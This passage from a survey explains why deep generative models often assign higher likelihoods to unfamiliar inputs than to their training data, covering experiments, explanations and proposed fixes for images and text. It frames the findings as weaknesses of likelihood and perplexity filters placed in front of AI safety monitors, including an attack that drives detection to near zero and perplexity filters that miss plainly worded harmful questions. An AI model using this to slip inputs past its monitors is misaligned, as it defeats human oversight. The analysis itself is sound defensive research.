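where D is the number of values in the input. The three pixels above take 6 bits, or 2 bits per dimension. Lower figures mean higher likelihoods. The unit comes from data compression, and Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, explain that a compressor built on the model could store x in about −log₂ p(x) bits. An uncompressed image takes 8 bits per dimension.

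### House numbers and handwritten digits

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the proposal with Glow, a normalizing flow. They trained one Glow on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and another on CIFAR-10, colour photographs of ten kinds of object such as dogs, horses and trucks. Then they measured the likelihood of unfamiliar images of the same size. These are the averages in bits per dimension:

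| Training data | Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than the images they were trained on. The model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.464 bits per dimension for new photographs of the kind it was trained on and 2.389 for house numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, a likelihood ratio of roughly 10^994 in favour of the house numbers. A compressor built on this model would need about 1,330 bytes for a new photograph and 917 bytes for a house number.

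The whole distribution of likelihoods was shifted, so these averages were not caused by a few odd images. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than portraits. One trained on ImageNet gave much higher likelihoods to house numbers than to ImageNet images, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100.

Nalisnick and colleagues also found the problem outside flows, in PixelCNN and in a VAE, both when the models were trained on clothing and tested on digits and when they were trained on objects and tested on house numbers. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports that a later version of PixelCNN had an AUROC of 0.091 when trained on clothing and 0.095 when trained on CIFAR-10, both far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

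The effect occurs in only one direction. A Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers, as it should, and one trained on digits gave clothing lower likelihoods than digits. The model trained on house numbers needed 2.057 bits per dimension for new house numbers, and the model trained on CIFAR-10 needed only 0.33 more for the same images. Its training photographs of animals and vehicles evidently contain most of what is in a picture of a house number.

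Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. In Glow, house numbers scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the Gaussian term but much higher on the volume term, so the volume term seemed to be the cause. They then trained a version whose volume term is the same for every input, and house numbers still had the higher likelihood. Stopping training early would not have helped, since house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged. They attribute the gap to the pixel values of house numbers, which vary less than those of CIFAR-10 images around roughly the same average.

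They also tried images with no content. Random noise, which is spread evenly over the input space, got 15.8 bits per dimension from the CIFAR-10 model, so a threshold would easily reject it. A uniformly grey image got 0.589, a higher likelihood than the average for any of the datasets, so the same threshold would accept it.

### Other evidence, for and against

Choi and colleagues found the same problem independently. Their Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, had these AUROCs:

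| Unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.075 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down | 0.506 |
| Celebrity portraits | 0.756 |
| Small ImageNet photographs | 0.938 |
| Random noise | 1.000 |

The method would have looked excellent if it had been tested only on noise or ImageNet. With a VAE trained on clothing, the AUROC for digits was 0.423, which is much closer to the 0.5 of a random ranking than to the 0 of a completely reversed one.

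Some density models do much better. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, point out that a classifier with only three hidden units can separate CIFAR-10 from house numbers with over 95% accuracy on each. They fitted a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to CIFAR-10, and its likelihoods separated the two datasets perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. Two masked autoregressive flows, which differ in design from Glow, did the same.

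The results on clothing were less clear. The Gaussian detected digits with an AUROC of 0.865, and a small masked autoregressive flow reached 0.918. A larger one gave new clothing images a much higher likelihood but reached only 0.735. Another flexible flow scored 0.5, no better than chance. The failure therefore depends on the model. Developers usually choose generative models by their likelihood on familiar data, but in these tests that likelihood did not predict how well a model detected unfamiliar data.

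Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) raise a different doubt in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*. They found that the official training and test images in this house-number dataset come from different distributions. They measured the difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the averages and covariances of image features. The distance was 3.3 between two random parts of the training set, but 16.7 between the training and test sets. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2. A diffusion model and a VAE trained on the SVHN training images assigned higher likelihoods to the test images than to the training images, apparently because the test set contains a higher proportion of simple images. The problem disappeared when Xiao and colleagues mixed the two sets and split them again.

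The SVHN test images that Nalisnick and colleagues used are unusually easy, so a random sample of house numbers would probably have given a smaller gap than 1.075 bits. But this hardly weakens their case. The test images are still real house numbers, which a detector trained on CIFAR-10 ought to reject, and the flaw doesn't affect pairs of datasets without SVHN, such as clothing and digits. It is a bigger problem when the model is trained on house numbers, because the easy test images may make the model seem better at rejecting other images than it is.

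### Diffusion models and newer flows

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. A deterministic version of this process can also run backwards, from image to noise, which yields a likelihood much as a flow does. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained such a model on CIFAR-10, and it still gave images of house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. (Likelihoods worked better when they trained it on a classifier's features instead of pixels.) *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025), which develops detectors for scientific models, reports the same reversal with another diffusion model.

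The effect varies in strength. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports an AUROC of 0.784 for a diffusion model trained on clothing and tested on digits, with a lower bound on the likelihood as the score. This is better than guessing, but the paper still considers the bound a poor detector.

The most recent results come from Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*. They trained flows by flow matching, a current method that teaches a network to move noise to images along smooth paths. These are the AUROCs of the likelihood:

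| Training data | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.105 | – | 0.496 |
| House numbers | – | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Portraits | 0.179 | 0.728 | – |

The original result has thus barely changed despite eight years of better generative models. Bomatter and colleagues also tested likelihood on damaged CIFAR-10 photographs. It detected added noise perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.20 for blurred images and 0.19 for images with altered contrast, so the model usually assigned these images a higher likelihood than clean ones.

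### A likelihood filter in front of a monitor

Suppose an operator puts a likelihood filter in front of a safety monitor and sets λ to accept 95% of familiar inputs. If the AUROC is 0.10, as with the house numbers, and the log-likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, the filter rejects only 0.03% of unfamiliar inputs. Out of 10,000 familiar inputs and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, it would send about 500 familiar inputs to review and most likely none of the unfamiliar ones. Reviewing a random 5% of all inputs would catch about 50 unfamiliar ones.

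A lower acceptance rate doesn't make the filter work. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) lists a false-positive rate of 100% at 80% detection for a likelihood model of clothing tested on digits. This means that a threshold that correctly classified 80% of one group misclassified all of the other.

The monitor behind the filter may also miss the unfamiliar inputs that the filter accepts. In the earlier energy score example, an image classifier was 99% confident about a house number, and a likelihood filter trained on CIFAR-10 would probably have accepted that image too. The operator would then have two checks that both indicate a normal input.

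An attacker can make detection worse. Choi and colleagues altered meaningless images to raise their likelihood under two VAEs, and the AUROC for detecting them fell to 0.00 and 0.001. This attack requires access to the generative model, whereas the house-number images received high likelihoods without any deliberate alteration.

Rejecting inputs with high likelihoods instead would only change which inputs get through. The flow trained on portraits gave house numbers higher likelihoods than portraits in most comparisons, but gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower ones, so a filter for that model would have to reject likelihoods that were either too high or too low. For the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on portraits was 0.496, so rejecting either high or low likelihoods would do little better than guessing.

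## Why do unfamiliar inputs get high likelihoods, and what repairs the fault?

The unfamiliar inputs that get unexpectedly high likelihoods are usually simpler than the training data. For example, models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles give high likelihoods to images of house numbers, which have plainer textures. Models trained on images of clothing do the same with handwritten digits, which are also plainer. A uniformly grey image, even simpler, got a higher likelihood than any dataset. Researchers agree on this pattern, but not on why simplicity raises the likelihood or whether a better model would avoid the problem. Nearly all their experiments use small images.

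### Less variation around the same average

Nalisnick and colleagues start from a standard approximation. Near a point x₀, the log-likelihood is roughly a constant plus a slope term and a curvature term:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + g·(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g contains the slopes of log p at x₀, and H its curvatures. Averaging this over the unfamiliar data and over the familiar data, then subtracting, removes the constant. If both datasets have their average at x₀, the slope term vanishes too, which leaves

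gap ≈ ½ Tr(H (Σ_unfamiliar − Σ_familiar))

where each Σ is a covariance matrix and Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. A positive gap means that the unfamiliar data have the higher average log-likelihood. In one dimension, the gap is half the curvature times the difference in variance. Around a peak the curvature is negative, so data with less variance than the familiar data get a positive gap.

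If a model is a standard Gaussian in each of 3,072 dimensions, its log-likelihood has a curvature of −1 in each dimension. When unfamiliar data have the same mean but a variance of 0.25, their log-likelihood is higher on average than that of familiar data, by ½ × (−1) × (0.25 − 1) = 0.375 per dimension. Over all dimensions the difference is 1,152, which corresponds to a likelihood about 10^500 times as high.

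For the version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every input, the gap depends on the variances of the pixel values. Summed over the image, these are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for the three colour channels of CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers. The formula becomes

gap ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

where the α's depend on the network's weights and σ² is the variance of the final Gaussian. Squares can't be negative, so the formula predicts higher likelihoods for house numbers whatever the weights are. This fits the earlier finding that averaging five separately trained models barely changed the gap.

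Nalisnick and colleagues also moved the pixel values of images towards mid-grey, which reduces their variance, and the likelihoods rose as predicted. But they call the approximation crude. It is accurate only near x₀, the average image, and most images are far from it. It also treats the training data as a single cluster around that average.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, try to repair the last of these faults. A flow normally maps all its training data to one Gaussian. They replace that Gaussian with a distribution that has several well-separated peaks, and assign each cluster of training images to one peak. An input then needs to be close to some cluster to get a high likelihood, and being close to the overall average no longer helps. In a two-dimensional test, a group of points outside both training clusters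 got an average log-likelihood of −4.87 with one Gaussian, not far below the −3.25 of familiar points. The same group averaged −40.11 with two peaks.

The repair also worked on pictures of trousers and sneakers, where using two peaks instead of one lowered Glow's average log-likelihood for digits from −1,372 to −2,680. However, one-peak models trained on only trousers or only sneakers still gave digits averages of −1,792 and −1,595, so mixing two clusters explains only part of the problem. Kamoi and Kobayashi used small subsets of each dataset because the full datasets would have needed many more clusters. The ordinary prompts a safety monitor receives would probably need even more.

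### The most likely point is not a typical one

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes a different explanation, based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the origin. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squares that each average 1, so it is close to 3,072, and the distance is close to √3,072, or 55.4. More than 99.9% of samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the origin.

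The log density at a distance of 55.4 is 1,536 lower than at the origin, so the origin is about 10^667 times as dense as a typical sample. Samples still don't land near it because there is so little space there. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r^3071, so the probability of landing in that shell is proportional to

r^3071 · exp(−r²/2)

which peaks at 55.4. If the origin represents a uniformly grey image, a likelihood filter will accept that image even though the model would practically never generate it. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that house numbers are a similar case, since models trained on CIFAR-10 give them high likelihoods but do not generate them.

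The inputs that a model does generate form its typical set, where the log-likelihood is close to its average value. The typicality test takes a batch of M inputs and accepts it if

|average of −log p over the batch − average of −log p over the training data| ≤ ε

To choose ε, the researchers draw many random batches from held-out familiar data and take the value that 99% of them stay below. The test therefore rejects likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. It flagged these shares of unfamiliar batches, and 1% to 5% of familiar ones:

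| Model and training data | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Printed letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Larger batches help because random variation averages out. With 25 inputs, it is a fifth as large as with one. But a monitor has to judge each prompt as it arrives, and prompts don't come in batches that are either all familiar or all unfamiliar. Larger batches also don't help if familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same average likelihood, as in the bottom row. With a Glow trained on portraits, CIFAR-10 photographs were closer to the training average than new portraits.

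In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues tried a version for single inputs, which measures how far an input's likelihood is from the median for familiar data. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.16 to 0.69 but lowered it on portraits from 0.88 to 0.77. A test based only on distance from the origin can also miss outliers. A list that repeats the same two numbers 1,536 times can be 55.4 units from the origin, although a random sample would never look like that.

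Wang and colleagues look for such patterns by predicting each pixel from the ones before it and checking whether the errors are correlated. The errors should be uncorrelated on familiar images, so correlations suggest that an image is unfamiliar. With the same model, this test reached 0.83 on house numbers and 0.97 on portraits. But with a model trained on small ImageNet photographs, it reached only 0.62 on house numbers, while the simpler test based on the median reached 0.93.

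Wang and colleagues also replaced the deep network with a plain Gaussian fitted to the pixels. Its likelihoods had an AUROC of 0.02 on house numbers, so the reversal isn't specific to deep networks. Just and Ghosal's Gaussian had separated the same two datasets perfectly, which suggests the result depends on how researchers fit the Gaussian. When Wang and colleagues applied their correlation test to the Gaussian's errors, the AUROC rose to 0.95. A Gaussian doesn't represent what an image shows, so they conclude that these pairs of datasets differ mostly in low-level detail. A repair that works on these pairs may still miss an unfamiliar subject photographed in a familiar style.

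### Predictable pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined what flows learn from images. Glow and similar flows consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one group of pixels, a, unchanged and uses it to transform the others, b:

new b = (b + t(a)) · exp(s(a))

A small network computes the shift t and the scale s. The layer adds the sum of its scales to the log-likelihood, so training favours large scales. But a large scale moves the result away from the centre of the final Gaussian, which lowers the likelihood, unless the shift has already brought b close to zero. The likelihood is therefore high when the network can predict the pixels in b from those in a.

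For example, a scale of s = 3 adds 3 to the log likelihood and multiplies the prediction error by about 20. If the network misses a pixel by 0.02, the scaled error is 0.4, which lowers the Gaussian log density by 0.08 and leaves a net gain of about 2.9. If it misses by 0.2, the scaled error is 4, which lowers the log density by 8 and leaves a net loss of about 5.

In the usual arrangement, the two groups of pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so the network can predict each pixel from its neighbours. This works for almost any smooth image. Layers trained on images of clothing also predicted the pixels of handwritten digits well.

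Kirichenko and colleagues then made the layers predict the whole top or bottom half of an image from the other half. The first layer did badly, but later layers reconstructed the missing half almost perfectly, even for digits. Earlier layers had encoded information about each half in the other, and later layers decoded it, since a network trained only on clothing couldn't have worked out half a digit from the other half.

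The researchers tried two changes to the network. One forces information about part of an image to pass through three layers before the flow can use it to predict the same part, and the other narrows the small network so that it cannot just copy its input. Both changes gave clothing higher average likelihoods than digits. With portraits and house numbers, the first change made the likelihoods about equal, while the second left house numbers with slightly higher likelihoods.

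A bigger change was to train the flow on 1,792 features from an image classifier instead of on pixels. Flows trained on the features of portraits or house numbers detected the other datasets with an AUROC close to 1, but the flow trained on CIFAR-10 features reached only 0.73 on house numbers. This approach also reintroduces feature collapse, because a flow cannot detect a difference that the classifier's features leave out.

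### Dividing by a background model

Simple images also need fewer bits, whichever model describes them. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average cost of describing data from a distribution Q with a model p into two parts:

average of −log₂ p(x) = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ p)

The entropy H(Q) is the average number of bits needed to encode an input from Q with a perfect model of Q. The divergence KL(Q ‖ p) is the average number of extra bits needed with p instead, which indicates unfamiliarity. For house numbers, the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needed 0.33 bits per dimension more than the Glow trained on house numbers. The second model isn't perfect either, so the divergence is at least that large, or about 1,020 bits per image. A likelihood filter doesn't detect this mismatch because it uses only the sum of the two terms, which is still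 lower for house numbers than for new CIFAR-10 photographs.

Dividing by the likelihood under a background model r removes the entropy:

average of log₂ (p(x)/r(x)) = KL(Q ‖ r) − KL(Q ‖ p)

A high ratio means the model of familiar data assigns the input a much higher likelihood than the background model does. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Ren and colleagues train the background model on randomly altered copies of the training data. The alterations destroy much of the specific content but preserve general statistics.

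They also applied the ratio to DNA, where the task was to recognise sequences from kinds of bacteria missing from the training data. Bacteria differ in how much of their DNA consists of the letters G and C, and this alone affects the likelihood. Suppose a background model gives G and C a probability of 0.35 each, and A and T 0.15 each. It then gives a 250-letter sequence a log-likelihood of −326 if 70% of the letters are G or C, and −305 if 80% are. Suppose the full model gives −300 to a familiar sequence with 70% and −298 to an unfamiliar one with 80%. The unfamiliar sequence has the higher likelihood, but its log ratio is only 7, compared with 26 for the familiar one.

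Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2020), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, use an ordinary image compressor as the background model. If L(x) is the length of the compressed image in bits, the score is

score = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

and a high score marks an image as unfamiliar. Under the CIFAR-10 model, a new photograph costs about 10,640 bits and a house number 7,340. If the compressor needed 18,000 bits for the photograph and 12,000 for the house number, their scores would be −7,360 and −4,660, so the house number would correctly look less familiar.

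Xiao, Yan and Amit, in *Likelihood Regret*, found that both repairs were unreliable on VAEs. They propose another score, which adjusts the VAE's encoder to fit the one image under test and measures how much the likelihood rises. A familiar image should gain little, because the encoder already suits it. These are the AUROCs for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10:

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Background ratio | Complexity correction (PNG) | Likelihood regret |
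|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.193 | 0.265 | 0.912 | 0.875 |
| Portraits | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.641 | 0.714 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.994 |
| Uniform colour | 0.258 | 0.470 | 1.000 | 0.974 |

Plain likelihood detected random noise perfectly, but with the complexity correction, noise almost always ranked as more familiar than inputs like the training data. Noise hardly compresses, so its compressed length L(x) is very large and outweighs its low likelihood. Likelihood regret did not fail this way, but it was mediocre on portraits and requires a separate optimisation for every input.

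### High density with little probability

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can assign high density to images it never generates. Probability is roughly density times volume, so a region with high density can still have very low probability if its volume is tiny.

In their example, a model in three dimensions has two Gaussian components. The familiar one is a thin sheet, with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and ε in the third. The unfamiliar one is a thin thread, with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and ε in the other two. If the thread has a small share δ of the probability, the ratio of the two peak densities is

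density of thread / density of sheet ≈ δ/ε

With δ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.00001, the centre of the thread is ten times as dense as the centre of the sheet, but only one sample in 10,000 comes from the thread.

The sheet has a local intrinsic dimension of 2 and the thread of 1. This is the number of directions in which an input can change while staying where the model concentrates its probability. Simple images can vary in fewer ways, so they should have a lower dimension. To estimate it for a flow, Kamkari and colleagues measure how strongly small steps in the latent space change the image, and count the independent directions in which the change exceeds a limit. They set that limit using only the training data. Their test has two thresholds:

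accept x if log p(x) > λ and dimension(x) > κ

It rejects ordinary unfamiliar inputs for their low likelihood and suspiciously simple ones for their low dimension. These are AUROCs for the same flows with different scores:

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Background ratio | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 | 0.951 |
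| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | Portraits | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.396 | 0.655 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.987 |
| House numbers | Portraits | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.099 | 0.996 |

Plain likelihood works on the pairs in the bottom two rows. Researchers often omit such pairs because they seem easy, but both older repairs made detection worse on them, and the background ratio did worse than guessing. An operator who doesn't know whether the next unfamiliar input will be simpler or more complex than the training data could lose more than they gain from using either repair.

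The figures for two thresholds overstate how well the method would work in practice, however, because the calculation uses the pair of thresholds that catches the most unfamiliar images at each false-alarm rate. An operator would have to choose the pair without seeing those images. Setting κ to zero turns the test into an ordinary likelihood filter, so an AUROC computed this way can't fall below that of likelihood. The equal scores in the bottom two rows therefore don't show that a fixed pair of thresholds would work in both directions. Even with the best pair chosen at each rate, the method reached only 0.655 on portraits.

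### Is the model at fault?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the high likelihoods to estimation error and reject the typical-set account. Nobody would expect the true CIFAR-10 distribution to produce an image of a house number, even in infinitely many samples. If its support, the set of inputs it can produce, contains no house numbers, then its density is zero at every house number, and a filter using that density would work perfectly. The high likelihoods that a trained model gives to house numbers must then be errors in the model.

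The typical-set account holds only if the two datasets' supports overlap, so that house numbers are possible but extremely rare CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues point out that no detector could then separate the datasets perfectly, because some images could have come from either, and that a wrong model could detect unfamiliar images better than the right one. To demonstrate the second point, they treated one trained Glow as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted new samples worse than the first (3.67 bits per dimension versus 3.45) but detected portraits better (an AUROC of 0.98 versus 0.96).

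They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time. A typical sequence of 100 tosses has about 75 heads, but the most probable single sequence is all heads. It is 3^25 (about 850 billion) times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads. People usually use the typical set because it is small and contains nearly all the probability. But swapping one of its 75-head sequences for the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size and slightly raises its probability. Size and probability alone therefore don't justify calling 100 heads unusual.

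The coin example is a good objection to defining familiar inputs by their typicality. The consequences of overlap are weaker evidence, because neither shows that the supports of familiar and unfamiliar data are separate. Imperfect detection is normal when two classes overlap. It also isn't surprising that another score can beat the true density of familiar data, since by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best score depends on the unfamiliar data too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of separate supports is untestable.

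Their most useful result is that a very small error can give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones. Suppose there are a million possible familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones. A model moves 1% of the probability from the familiar images to the unfamiliar ones. Each familiar image now has a probability of 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, and each unfamiliar one has a higher probability of 0.01/10,000 = 10⁻⁶. The average negative log-likelihood of familiar images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8256. With 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to make each of them more likely than a familiar one. The average then rises only to 13.8156, which developers who choose a model by its fit to familiar data would hardly notice.

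This is the same situation as the thread and the sheet, but with a count of images instead of volume. Kamkari and colleagues also think that the supports of CIFAR-10 and house numbers are separate, but they don't accept poor fit as a general explanation. Their flows assigned higher likelihoods to some unfamiliar datasets than to samples the flows had generated. A model's density is exactly right for the samples it generates, so in this case a perfect fit doesn't prevent the failure. This isn't quite a counterexample to Zhang and colleagues, though, because a flow has positive density everywhere, so its support overlaps with every dataset.

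### A change of coordinates

In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, Le Lan and Dinh argue that density is the wrong quantity to use even when the model has no error. A density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the coordinates used to describe an input. Let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that small values are rare. The same quantity could equally be recorded as z = x² or w = x⁴. The density in a new coordinate is the old density divided by the slope of the change, which is 2x for z and 4x³ for w:

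| Point | Density of x | Density of z = x² | Density of w = x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| x = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

A filter that accepts the densest 95% rejects points with x below 0.22 if it uses x, and points with x above 0.97 if it uses w. If it uses z, every point has the same density, so neither a likelihood threshold nor the typicality test can distinguish any point from the rest. The results differ even though the three descriptions contain the same information and their densities are exactly right.

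The same can happen in any number of dimensions. If a score s(x) stays above some positive constant, stretching one coordinate by a factor of p(x)/s(x) divides the density p(x) by that factor, which leaves s(x). So any ranking given by such a score is also the likelihood ranking in some set of coordinates. Even if the data must follow a standard Gaussian before and after the change of coordinates, a suitable change can swap the densities of one familiar and one unfamiliar point. There is therefore no special reason to measure density in a flow's Gaussian latent space.

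An image's coordinates are its pixel values, which depend on the camera's sensor and later processing. Engineers designed both for purposes unrelated to filtering. Text is made of discrete tokens, which can't be stretched in this way, but the choice of tokens also affects the probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues reply that a point with zero density in one coordinate system has zero density in all of them, so images outside the support stay outside it. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere. Both are right under their own assumptions. But the models in these experiments assign some density to every image, so an operator can't rely on zero density to identify unfamiliar ones.

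Likelihood ratios avoid the problem because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same slope. If the background density is 1 everywhere in x, the ratio is 2x. In w, the densities are 1/(2x²) and, for the background, 1/(4x³), so the ratio is still 2x. Using likelihood alone, as Bishop's filter does, is equivalent to using a likelihood ratio with a uniform background. A density that is uniform in x is not uniform in w, so the choice of coordinates determines which background is assumed.

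### Which explanations are compatible

Most of the explanations are compatible because they describe the same images in different ways. An image with smooth patches of colour has predictable pixels, needs few bits, and tends to vary less and in fewer directions. The variance account is the crudest version of this idea. Kirichenko and colleagues explain why flows in particular give such images high density, and the geometric account explains how flows can do this without ever generating such images. The typical-set account also distinguishes density from probability, and the objections of Zhang and colleagues don't refute that part of it.

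The underlying disagreement is about the true density of familiar data at a house number, which nobody can measure. The training data don't determine the density a model assigns there either. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any model with a bounded density, there is another that gives every training example the same likelihood as the first but gives any chosen set of other images an arbitrarily high density. They also trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset while lowering that of another, and the flows learned to separate them. Zhang and colleagues did the same with an autoregressive model and found that it fit familiar images no worse. There are therefore models that reject house numbers and fit CIFAR-10 just as well, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

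This favours estimation error as the immediate cause of the reversal on these image datasets. It doesn't provide a general repair, because the researchers had to supply the images to reject. The other repairs also depend on assumptions about unfamiliar inputs, but these are less explicit. A compressor works as a background model if unfamiliar images are easy to compress, which is true of house numbers but not of noise. The typicality test depends on unfamiliar inputs having unusual likelihoods, but the printed letters had much the same likelihoods as clothing. A threshold on intrinsic dimension helps only with inputs that are simpler than the training data.

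## Do likelihoods work better on text?

Raw likelihoods also fail on text. They are too high for short or repetitive passages, just as they are for smooth images. Ratios of two likelihoods have done better on text than on images, probably because a large pre-trained language model makes a good background model. In 2026, researchers built a guard model whose verdict is such a ratio. On average, it was better calibrated than the twelve guards they compared it with, but a ratio can't show that a text fits neither "safe" nor "unsafe".

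### Perplexity

The likelihood of a text shrinks with every token, so researchers usually report perplexity, which averages over the T tokens of the text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

Predictable text has low perplexity. If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had guessed among four equally likely tokens each time.

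Raw likelihood favours short texts. Ten tokens with a probability of 1/10 each have a likelihood of 10⁻¹⁰. A hundred tokens with a probability of 1/5 each are more predictable, but their likelihood is about 10⁻⁷⁰. Perplexity corrects this, giving 10 for the short text and 5 for the long one, but it has a weaker bias towards long texts because the model has little context for the first few tokens. Suppose the first five tokens of any text have a probability of 1/100 each and all later ones 1/10. A text of 10 tokens then has a perplexity of 32, and one of 100 tokens has a perplexity of 11.

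*Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found this bias against short texts in experiments. It also found that repeated passages lower perplexity and that punctuation can change it a lot. A repeated token is the textual counterpart of the uniformly grey image, because repetition can make even nonsense look normal. If the first copy of a token has a probability of 1/10,000, the second 1/2 and the next eighteen 0.9 each, the twenty copies have a perplexity of 1.8, lower than almost any real sentence. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) disregards its own perplexity results for this reason, having found that they did not match the texts' coherence.

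Perplexity also depends more on how common the phrasing is than on what the text means. If "bomb" is ten times less probable than "cake" as the last word of the six-word question "How do I make a cake", replacing "cake" with "bomb" multiplies the perplexity by 10^(1/6), or about 1.5. Keeping "cake" but phrasing the question so oddly that each of the other five words becomes ten times less probable multiplies the perplexity by 10^(5/6), or about 6.8. A perplexity filter would therefore react much more strongly to the odd question about a cake than to the plain one about a bomb.

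### News from another publisher

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned a model to summarise BBC articles and then gave it text from other sources. They scored each input by the perplexity of the model's summary, a score similar to a classifier's softmax confidence. Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles tended to have lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles, so the AUROC for detecting them was 0.424, worse than guessing. A common response to a CNN article was "All images are copyrighted", which is useless as a summary but is a stock phrase that a model could easily give a high probability.

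Their alternative uses the model's internal vectors. They average these vectors over all the tokens of a text, measure the Mahalanobis distance to the training data, and subtract the same kind of distance to a broad collection of web text. For a Gaussian, this distance equals −2 times the log density plus a constant. The difference between the two distances is therefore also a likelihood ratio with a background model, but for features instead of words. These are some of the AUROCs, with distances measured on the output for summaries and on the input for translations from English to French:

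| Task | Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.958 |
| Summaries | Stories from Reddit | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| Translation | Film and television subtitles | 0.359 | 0.969 |
| Translation | Medical text | 0.363 | 0.840 |
| Translation | Legal text | 0.392 | 0.389 |

Both scores failed on legal text. Ren and colleagues note that 48.8% of the distinct words in that text also occur in the training data, more than for any other test set. The failure did little harm because the model translated legal text well, so a detector that flagged it would have withheld good translations.

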